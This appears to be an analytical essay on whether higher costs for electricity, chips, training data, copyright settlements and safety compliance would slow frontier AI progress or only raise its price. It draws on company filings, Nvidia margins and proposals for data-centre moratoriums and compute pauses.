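# Does Raising the Cost of Frontier AI Slow Its Progress or Only Raise Its Price?

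## How could a higher cost slow AI, and why might it not?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work of building them. Few companies do this work because it is so expensive. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that computing for one leading training run cost about $500 million, and expected the next generation of models to need $1 billion to $10 billion.

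More expensive electricity, copyright suits, planning fights and safety rules can all raise the cost of frontier AI. Whether they also slow its progress is a separate question, but American voters and legislators have begun to act as though that question were settled. Bernie Sanders's Senate office counted more than 100 local moratoriums on data centres by March 2026, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in that November's midterm elections.

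### What a frontier developer buys

Compute is computing power used for AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or count chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A developer needs chips, a data centre to house and cool them, and constant electricity. Hyperscalers, companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, build very large data centres and fund them largely from their own profits. A debt-financed lab pays for its compute mostly with outside capital, including debt that its suppliers and landlords raise.

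The remaining costs are staff, data and legal costs. Developers pay workers to clean and label data, and the owners of books, news and pictures may want licence fees or damages. Legal costs include lawyers, compliance staff, insurance and settlements.

Developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. In training, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal connections until its outputs improve. Bengio and colleagues describe training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Experiments are trial runs in which researchers look for better methods. Training and experiments together make up research compute, while inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody asks it something. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. Developers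 can also move chips from one use to another. If compute becomes scarce, a developer can ration its customers' use to protect its research, at least until it needs the lost revenue.

Developers want ever more compute because of scaling laws, which are observed patterns in which a model's errors fall by a fairly predictable amount as its size, training data and compute increase. Adding a fixed amount of compute each time soon achieves little, so developers have to multiply it. If ten times the compute cuts errors by a tenth, cutting them by another tenth takes a hundred times the original compute, and the next cut takes a thousand times. Sustaining the same rate of improvement therefore takes ever-larger investments, which is why the cost of compute might matter.

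Algorithmic progress means that better methods can achieve the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency grows twofold to sixfold, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold to thirtyfold a year. The range is wide enough to leave doubt about how much recent progress came from spending and how much came from better ideas.

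Capability has no natural unit, but one common measure is the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50 per cent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

### From a dearer input to slower progress

According to the argument that higher costs slow AI, a more expensive input such as electricity makes compute more expensive, so developers buy less compute than they otherwise would, and capability grows more slowly. Each step passes on only part of the effect, so the size of the slowdown depends on how much each step passes on.

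Economists describe the third step with elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. If the price of petrol rises by 10 per cent and drivers buy 3 per cent less of it, the elasticity of demand is −0.3, and drivers spend nearly 7 per cent more on petrol. If developers respond to the price of compute in the same way, a higher price mostly raises their spending and only slightly reduces the amount of compute they use.

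For small changes, the first three steps multiply together:

*fall in compute bought ≈ rise in the input's price × the input's share of the price of compute × pass-through × size of the elasticity*

Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer as a higher price. Two hypothetical cases show how much the effect on compute purchases can vary. In the first, electricity makes up a tenth of the price of an hour of compute, and the price of electricity rises by half. The supplier's cost goes up by 5 per cent of the old compute price. If the supplier passes on half of that, the compute price rises by 2.5 per cent, and with an elasticity of −0.5 developers buy 1.25 per cent less. In the second, chips make up half of the compute price, and the price of chips doubles. If the supplier passes on the whole increase and developers have a fixed sum to spend, they buy a third less compute.

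A higher input cost might not slow AI, for several reasons. The input may be a small share of the cost of compute, as electricity was in the example, so even a steep rise in its price barely raises the price of compute. Suppliers may accept thinner margins to keep a large customer and pass on less of the increase. If compute does become more expensive, a hyperscaler that expects to gain a great deal from being first may pay the higher price out of profits and order as many chips as before. A debt-financed lab has to persuade lenders and investors to cover the increase.

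Relocation limits the cost increase itself. A state that makes its own data centres more expensive cannot raise a developer's costs by much more than the cost of moving, because the developer would then build elsewhere.

Better algorithms act on the last step by getting more capability from whatever compute is left. Developers can cheaply make a small model capable through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, the stronger model must already exist, so distillation spreads capability without directly advancing the frontier. Other methods could let a leading developer go further on less compute, but researchers need compute to find them. If more expensive compute means fewer experiments, algorithmic progress may also slow and make up for less of the lost compute.

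### Price, quantity and delay

All of this assumes that a developer can get more compute by paying more. A price measure, such as a tax on compute, a higher grid tariff or a licence fee for training data, makes an activity more expensive but lets the buyer decide whether to go ahead. A quantity measure, such as a building moratorium, caps, delays or forbids the activity. A lawsuit over the use of books to train AI can lead to either, because the court may order the developer to pay the authors damages or to stop using their books.

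The difference matters most for rich developers, who can keep buying compute when a measure raises its price. Under a cap on total compute, they can outbid others for the compute that exists, but they can't increase the total. A cap slows progress only if it is a binding constraint, meaning that loosening it would speed progress. A cap above what developers would have built anyway changes nothing. Which limits bind today is disputed. Bengio and colleagues judge that chip manufacturing and energy production leave room for training compute to keep growing at current rates until around 2030. Their judgment concerns what the world could produce, and a developer who needs a grid connection in a particular county next year may still be unable to get one.

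How long an effect lasts is a further matter. In a one-off delay, progress arrives later by a fixed time and then continues at its old pace. In a lasting slowdown, the rate of growth falls and the lag keeps getting longer. Take the invented figures again, with compute growing fivefold a year. The developer that has a third less compute than it planned reaches each target about three months late, and it stays three months late. The developer that lost 1.25 per cent is late by about three days. Now suppose that growth itself drops from fivefold to fourfold a year. The developer falls about seven weeks behind in the first year and another seven weeks in every year after that, so that five years later it is some eight months behind and still slipping. (These sums follow compute alone and leave out any effect of fewer experiments on algorithms.)

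A single jump in price, with budgets growing as before, is an example of the first kind. The second kind requires constraints that keep tightening. Costs could rise every year, a cap could stay fixed while demand grows, investors could lose confidence, or a lack of experiments could slow research.

Even a one-off delay may be worth having. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes here for himself, defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that even limited or temporary success at this can make a significant difference. The value of a three-month delay depends on what people do with the time.

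### The case for a lever

Some opponents of pausing AI or data centers agree with supporters of a pause that infrastructure limits AI progress. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht accepts that new techniques have tended to arrive at the edge of what existing compute makes feasible, and that hardware and infrastructure still hold back further jumps. Koopman and Frazier are blunter in *The problem with pausing data centers*, writing that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Opponents do, however, have a motive to make a moratorium sound drastic.

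AI infrastructure is also hard to hide and slow to build. A large data centre needs land, permits and a lot of power in one place, and public bodies already decide on some of these. Chips are easier to control than electricity, which many places can generate and which a developer can produce with its own gas turbines. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that a single Dutch company makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips.

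Several proposals would restrict the computing power that AI depends on. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt new AI data centres across the United States until national safeguards exist for safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment. Sanders's Senate office says the law would slow AI development. To limit relocation abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to compute to prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems.

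David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk, thinks a ban on new data centres would not be enough. With 26 researchers, he proposes a "hardwired" pause, in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The plan would shut off research compute but let inference compute grow, so customers would keep the models they have. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the full version would last about ten years and assumes that both the United States and China take part.

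All of these measures limit quantity. None relies on higher costs to discourage developers, so they don't support raising power bills as a safety policy. There is also a case for raising costs, but it is more conditional. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut investment sharply if their spending on AI fails to bring in revenue, and that the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially. Higher costs would bring those cuts closer. This could matter a good deal to a lab whose lenders are already nervous, and hardly at all to a company with large profits to spend.

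### The case that only the price rises

Writing in a personal capacity in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that a moratorium would not stop AI development, though it might slow the growth of data centres somewhat. She thinks regulating buildings to limit compute, and thereby capability, is too indirect to work because developers can find land, power and cooling in many countries. She gives the example of Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 while building continued elsewhere in the region. This shows that data centres can move, but it is weaker evidence about a ban covering the whole of the United States, since Singapore is a city-state with much larger neighbours.

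Some critics share the fear behind the proposals. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post by a writer who favours an international treaty against superintelligence, estimates that a full year without construction might delay frontier capabilities by only months. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers would spend their money on better research with the chips they have, or on power supplies for when building resumes. The post gives no model to support the estimate. Even so, a delay of a few months from a one-year freeze is a reasonable result by the standards of this debate, and the disagreement is partly about whether to call it a success. Leicht objects that if only the United States stops, he expects compute, capital and talent to move to another country, out of reach of the voters who asked for the pause.

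A commentary on the trade site DevX predicts that if the supply of compute stalls while demand surges, prices will rise and big firms will buy what there is, leaving start-ups, universities and local businesses without. The logic is sound, but the commentary has no data on who actually dropped out. A measure of this kind could shrink the field without slowing its leaders, and might even help them by removing rivals for chips and staff.

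Opponents of a data centre moratorium do not quite agree on whether it would slow AI. Kimball, in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China*, holds that it would not, and that it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Koopman and Frazier say that pausing data centres pauses AI. Both can be right only if they mean different things by "AI". A moratorium could hold back American developers a great deal while slowing the world's frontier only a little, provided that somebody else has the chips, power and money to carry on.

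## How much do energy, data and legal costs add to the bill?

How much a more expensive input adds to the bill depends on its share of the total, and developers have seldom published cost breakdowns. Researchers used to estimate them from chip counts and rental prices. Since October 2026, firmer figures have been available for one company, Anthropic, which disclosed its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling stock to the public.

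### What one model costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Chips outlast a single training run, so for hardware the researchers counted only the value lost during each run. They assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in a year because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million including electricity, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

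The electricity cost of a final training run was estimated by multiplying the chips' rated power by the fraction they actually draw, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, the hours of use and the price per kilowatt-hour. On average, electricity made up 9 per cent of the run's cost, AI chips 44 per cent, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, and the network linking the servers 17 per cent.

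For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also counted research staff and the compute used for experiments and failed attempts. Including these lowered electricity's share to between 2 and 6 per cent of the total. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent and staff, including their equity, for 29 to 49 per cent. The staff figures are uncertain because they rest on guesses about how much time each person listed on a research paper gave to the project. The totals leave out data and data-centre buildings, so every reported share is somewhat too high. None of the models is newer than 2023.

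Training has become far more expensive since then, but electricity's share of the cost doesn't seem to have changed much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. It started from 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, a figure it inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts. Epoch doubled that to cover the other hardware in the building, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and took three quarters of the result because chips in training rarely draw their full power.

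At a rent of roughly $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million, close to the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues gave for a leading run. Epoch AI reached the same sum in a separate calculation from depreciation and power costs. It assumed that power cost between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts the electricity at $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the total. Training also used about 750 million litres of water. It emitted as much as 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because xAI powered the site mainly with mobile gas turbines. A hypothetical carbon tax of $100 a tonne would have added up to $15 million, or 3 per cent.

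### Research that never becomes a product

A figure such as $490 million leaves out most of what a developer spends on research compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion of "research compute" as one instalment of a cost spread over several years. Epoch guessed that there were two instalments, which would make research compute $2 billion and bring the total for research and development, including training compute, to $5 billion.

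It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. The rest paid for experiments, data that models generated for other models, and models that OpenAI never released.

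OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their finances before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample, and the error bars are wide. These are also shares of spending, not computation. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often than chips in a final run, so final runs take a larger share of computation than of spending.

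Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. A factor of ten suggests that they left out a lot of general research, and that staff make up a smaller share of the total cost than they found. The split also affects how much of a developer's spending a policy reaches. A tax on chips or power falls on the entire research budget, while a fee or compulsory test for each finished model would have applied to about a tenth of OpenAI's.

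Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free users accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for those six months, so running the company cost about $17 billion. Compute made up 53 per cent of that. Sales and marketing, which includes the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude, made up roughly $3 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so, about 30 per cent, covered research staff, data, lawyers, compliance, offices and everything else.

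An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion. Staff and other items besides compute accounted for $2.9 billion of that, again 30 per cent. The total was too low or left some costs out, since the revenue and operating loss in the later filing imply spending of about $12.7 billion for that year.

### A gigawatt for a year

A data centre that draws a constant gigawatt (GW) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build, according to a sponsored article in The Information. Spread evenly over five years, that is $10 billion a year. Electricity would then make up 5 per cent of the $10.5 billion annual total, and doubling its price would raise that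 total by 5 per cent.

All three assumptions are debatable. The $60 price is on the low side. Epoch AI uses about $83, an average of industrial prices in the American states where data centres are being built. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on Investing.com, reports that the brokerage Bernstein uses $150.

Huang's $50 billion is an upper figure, and he sells the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware.

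The useful life of the chips is the least certain of the three. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, which rents out chips and benefits financially if they last longer, told The Information that old Nvidia chips still earn strong returns well beyond their expected lifespan. If he is right, hardware costs less per year, which lowers the total bill and makes electricity a larger share of it.

| Assumptions | Hardware and buildings per year | Electricity per year | Doubling the power price adds |
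|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, 5 years, $60 per MWh | $10.0 billion | $0.53 billion | 5.0% |
| Same, with power at $83 | $10.0 billion | $0.73 billion | 6.8% |
| Same, with power at $150 | $10.0 billion | $1.31 billion | 11.6% |
| $44 billion, 5 years, $60 | $8.8 billion | $0.53 billion | 5.6% |
| $50 billion, 3 years, $60 | $16.7 billion | $0.53 billion | 3.1% |
| $50 billion, 7 years, $60 | $7.1 billion | $0.53 billion | 6.9% |
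| $50 billion, 7 years, $150 | $7.1 billion | $1.31 billion | 15.5% |

The example also assumes that the site always runs at full capacity, and it leaves out the cost of capital, which is the interest an owner pays or the other returns it gives up. Epoch AI corrects both in a model of a typical one-gigawatt data centre owned by an American hyperscaler. The equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, so consumption falls to about 7.1 TWh a year. Including capital, maintenance, tax, land and staff, the centre costs $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity accounts for about $590 million, or 7 per cent. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, the annual total would be about $13 billion and electricity's share would fall below 5 per cent.

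Epoch also assumes that the centre takes all its power from the grid. A developer that builds its own gas turbines pays more for the facility and perhaps for the energy.

Hardware prices have a much larger effect than power prices. IT equipment makes up about two thirds of the capital cost in Epoch's figures, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the share at around 80 per cent. On the five-year assumptions, doubling the price of that equipment would add between 64 and 76 per cent to the yearly cost. A 7 or 8 per cent rise in the price of chips, servers and networks would cost the owner as much as a doubling of the price of power.

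Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its value. Running at full use, the same centre would spend about $53 million a year on electricity at $60 per MWh. Its owner could pay double that price for more than nine years before the extra cost matched the loss from a one-year delay, ignoring that early losses weigh more than later ones. Developers therefore have good reason to accept expensive power if it arrives sooner, and high electricity prices alone are unlikely to deter them.

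The sums are still large in dollars. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. If 7 per cent of that goes to electricity, doubling the price of electricity would cost OpenAI and its suppliers an extra $3.5 billion a year.

### Data

Besides paying for labelling and licences, developers commission training environments, which are simulated tasks (such as fixing a broken program) that a model practises and is scored on. They also use their own models to write training examples. Denain and Wu count the cost of generating these examples as research compute, so the compute bill already includes some of the spending on data.

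Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of data, and Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't list it separately, but the breakdown does give a rough ceiling. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes $86 million of that, or 27 per cent, to things other than compute and staff. At Z.ai that share was 15 per cent in the first half of the year. Unless the companies recorded data purchases under compute or staff, doubling the price of data would have added less than those percentages to their total spending, because the remainder also covers marketing, rent and other overheads.

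Data accounts for at most 30 per cent of Anthropic's spending, but that share also has to cover research staff, so the limit is too high to be of much use. Data could still cost more than electricity. If a tenth of Anthropic's spending went on data, doubling the price of data would add 10 per cent to its total costs, well over twice what doubling the price of power would add. The published accounts don't contain the evidence needed to show that data is a trivial expense.

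When human labelling becomes more expensive, a developer can also have models generate and grade more of the training examples, which moves the expense from data to compute. The accounts don't show how far this substitution can go before quality suffers.

### Copyright suits

The best-documented price for training data comes from a lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books. The judge found that training a model on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he held that fair use did not protect keeping pirated copies in a permanent library, as the law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains.

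A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at up to $3,000 each, according to NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*. In November 2026, Sher Tremonte still described it as apparently the largest copyright settlement by an AI company.

The settlement came to $3,000 a book. Buying one copy of each title at an assumed $30 would have cost Anthropic about $14 million, or 1 per cent of the settlement, and on this judge's reading of the law it could then have trained on them. The settlement was therefore mostly the price of piracy, which a developer can avoid by buying its books. Costs would be higher, and would recur, if another court held that training itself needs a licence. If Anthropic had to pay the settlement's rate for these books again every year, that would add about 4 per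 cent to its costs at its pace of spending in early 2026.

The $1.5 billion became a much smaller burden as Anthropic's revenue grew. It was nearly four times the $386 million that Daily Sabah gives as the company's revenue for 2024, the year the authors sued, and about a third of the $4.59 billion the company took in during 2025. Tully reports that revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion every twelve days.

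Anthropic's funding has also grown. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total it has raised at $141 billion. Tully's article reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, while Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, report about $132 billion. The settlement is about 1 per cent of either figure. Muppidi and Hirsch also report that interest on this money brought in more than $1 billion in six months.

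Anthropic is also paying in stages. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still had $1.2 billion recorded as owed in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Litigation takes years, and a company whose revenue grows tenfold in that time can pay from a much larger income than it had when it took the books.

In August 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also sued Anthropic over thousands of songs and lyrics, asking for up to $150,000 for each work it wilfully infringed. Mint's *Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion* notes that damages could reach several billion dollars. At the maximum rate it would take 10,000 songs to match the book settlement, and the publishers would have to prove that the copying was wilful. They argue that the earlier settlement failed to deter Anthropic and that such a valuable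 company treats it as a cost of doing business. The publishers have an interest in making this argument, but the figures support it.

NDTV Profit also lists suits by authors and publishers who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement, four copyright actions in Canada, and a claim by Reddit over the use of its data. Anthropic disputes them all. If it lost every case and paid a hypothetical total of $5 billion, that would be about 15 per cent of one year's costs at the pace of early 2026. It would pay this only once, but a court could also order it to stop using a model, and it could not resolve that by paying.

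### Complying with safety rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess the risks and report serious incidents. State laws such as California's require large developers to publish safety plans. Compliance takes mainly staff time and some compute. A careful developer would do much of this work anyway, so the extra cost is hard to isolate, even for the company itself.

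Rough sums still give a sense of the scale. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 a year for the pay of a member of research staff. A compliance department of 500 people at that rate would cost $165 million a year, about half of one per cent of what Anthropic was spending in early 2026. To match the effect of a doubling in the price of electricity, the department would need nearly 4,000 people. (Pay has probably risen since, which would lower that number.)

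Compulsory tests would also use compute. If they used a tenth as much compute as the final training runs, and those runs account for a tenth of research compute, the tests would add 1 per cent to the research compute bill, or over $100 million a year for Anthropic.

These headcounts and test budgets are guesses, and a strict regulator could ask for more. Still, a rule would have to be very demanding for paperwork and testing alone to reach even 5 per cent of a leading developer's costs. The share would be much higher for a smaller developer such as MiniMax, where the same 500 people would have cost nearly 40 per cent of what the company was spending in 2025.

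### What doubling each input would add

The table uses Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, doubled to give a yearly total of about $34 billion. It assumes that the company keeps buying the same quantities and that suppliers pass on every cost increase. The hardware and electricity rows apply the one-gigawatt estimates to Anthropic's compute bill. The figures in these two rows are probably too high, because part of that bill is suppliers' profit.

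| Input | Present cost per year | Doubling it adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | $17.9 billion | 53% | Company accounts |
| Chips, servers and networks | $11–14 billion | 34–40% | Estimate |
| Electricity | About $1.3 billion | About 4% (range 2–8%) | Estimate |
| Research staff, data, legal work, compliance and other overheads together | About $10 billion | About 30% | Estimate from company accounts |
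| Data alone | Unknown | Less than 30% | Ceiling only |
| Copyright settlements | $1.5 billion, once | About 4%, in one year only | Court-approved sum |
| Compliance | $0.17 billion | 0.5% | Invented example of 500 staff |

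## When compute costs more, who pays and how much less is bought?

The yearly sums for Anthropic left out the possibility that suppliers absorb part of a cost increase or that the company buys less. The division of a cost between buyers and sellers, which economists call its incidence, depends mostly on which side can more easily give up the trade and hardly at all on which side is billed.

### When the number of chips is fixed

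Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip maker can produce only one million chips this year. Each chip costs $10,000 to make and will use $3,000 of electricity over its working life. Some buyers could earn more from a chip than others. If buyers are ranked by how much they would pay, the millionth would pay at most $43,000 for a chip and its electricity together. The chip maker can therefore charge $40,000 and still sell every chip. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods, is 75 per cent. Most of the $40,000 is a scarcity premium, which buyers pay because chips are in short supply.

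A government then adds a charge that doubles the electricity cost to $6,000. The millionth buyer still won't pay more than $43,000 in total, so the chip maker has to cut its price to $37,000 to sell the last chip. It still earns $27,000 on each chip, so it has no reason to make fewer. All million chips are still sold and used, buyers pay the same total as before, and the whole charge comes out of the chip maker's margin.

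This no longer works once rivals have had several years to build factories. In the extreme case, competition pushes the price of a chip down to the $10,000 it costs to make. Sellers then have no premium to give up, so buyers pay the full charge. If buyers have a fixed sum to spend, they buy 19 per cent fewer chips than they would without the charge.

| Case | Price of a chip | Chip plus electricity | Gross margin | Chips sold |
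|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply, no charge | $40,000 | $43,000 | 75% | 1.0 million |
| Fixed supply, with charge | $37,000 | $43,000 | 73% | 1.0 million |
| Supply adjusts, no charge | $10,000 | $13,000 | 0% | 3.3 million |
| Supply adjusts, with charge | $10,000 | $16,000 | 0% | 2.7 million |

Real markets fall somewhere in between, because a chip maker with few rivals keeps some of its margin for years. Companies plan new factories based on the prices they expect when the factories open, so a charge they expect to last can reduce the chip supply in 2029 without reducing it in 2026.

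The premium goes to whoever owns the scarce thing, which may be memory or a building with a grid connection instead of the chip design. Companies that rent out chips collect some of it. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that one of them, Nebius, raised its rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. By the method that gave Grok 4's electricity use, an H100 and its share of the building draw about 1.26 kilowatts, which costs roughly 10 cents an hour at $83 per MWh. If the price of power doubled, the owner would lose another 10 cents an hour and keep the chip running, because switching it off would lose several dollars. Nebius's single price rise was worth more than six times as much. (Some leases make the tenant pay for power, and then the tenant bears the cost until the lease ends.)

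Nvidia probably charges less than its customers would pay. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to 100 per cent growth the following year but that it could supply only about 70 per cent. In November it raised the 70 per cent to 75, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, and still described demand as far above supply. With customers queuing at the current price, a charge on electricity might not lower chip prices at all. Some buyers would leave the queue and those who got chips would earn less from them, but Nvidia would sell the same number.

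### How much margin there is to give up

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia posts 103% revenue growth in Q3, reports $115.8 billion earnings* (2026). Not all of that is scarcity premium, because the margin also covers operating expenses such as chip design and software. But those expenses are much smaller than the margin. Nvidia had forecast about $9 billion of them on $108 billion of sales for that quarter, so it could absorb a large cost increase and remain very profitable.

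The price of memory offers a partial test of whether it would. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected. She forecast that the gross margin would fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2027, then settle at 72 to 73 per cent over the next financial year, once price increases took effect.

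Those percentages allow a rough estimate of pass-through. If a product sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25, a drop in the margin to 71.5 per cent at the same price means the cost has risen to $28.50. To bring the margin up to 72.5 per cent, Nvidia would have to raise the price to about $103.60. Its customers would then cover the whole $3.50 increase, after Nvidia had absorbed it for about a quarter. The estimate is uncertain because the ends of the two forecast ranges allow anything from no pass-through to nearly twice the cost increase, and changes in the mix of products also affect the average margin. Still, even with a 75 per cent margin, Nvidia seems to be planning to charge its customers for more expensive memory, and it can do so because they want more chips than it can deliver.

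Gross margins have risen quickly at labs that sell access to models. Before Anthropic disclosed its accounts, *Ways to think about token pricing*, by the technology analyst Evans, cited widely reported margins of 40 to 50 per cent for inference. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Subtracting partner fees and marketing as well leaves 66 cents.

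Even the 66-cent figure makes the business look better than it is, because models go out of date so fast. Models released since April brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue between July and September, which makes much of its research a running cost. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, shows that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would lower the gross margin to about 55.5 per cent, though it acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those costs include research, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 85 per cent.

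Customer payments would still have covered Anthropic's serving costs, partner fees and marketing if serving costs had risen fivefold, so more expensive compute gave the company no reason to turn customers away. Research was more exposed to higher compute prices. A 10 per cent rise in the price of all Anthropic's compute would have added about $0.9 billion to its costs in the first half of 2026, more than doubling its operating loss. The company would have had to get that money from customers or investors, or run fewer experiments.

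### What happened when prices rose in 2026

Renting chips became much more expensive in 2026, though estimates of the rise vary widely. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 per cent in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rises since January of 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35 per cent for the H100, using figures from the data firm Ornn. Another firm, Silicon Data, recorded a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Part of the gap may arise because the firms track different contracts. Prices for short-notice rentals swing more than those under long contracts because they apply to leftover capacity.

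A frontier developer buys most of its compute under long contracts, so these indices overstate how fast its own costs rose. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that customers who had signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years still paid less than the current rate. Cloud companies could raise those customers' prices only on renewal. The hourly price of an H100 on a new one-year contract still rose by 60 per cent in the year to October, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

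Memory prices rose too. Nebius raised the rent on one type of server memory by about 41 per cent in its October price list. Nvidia tried to secure supplies years ahead, and its commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

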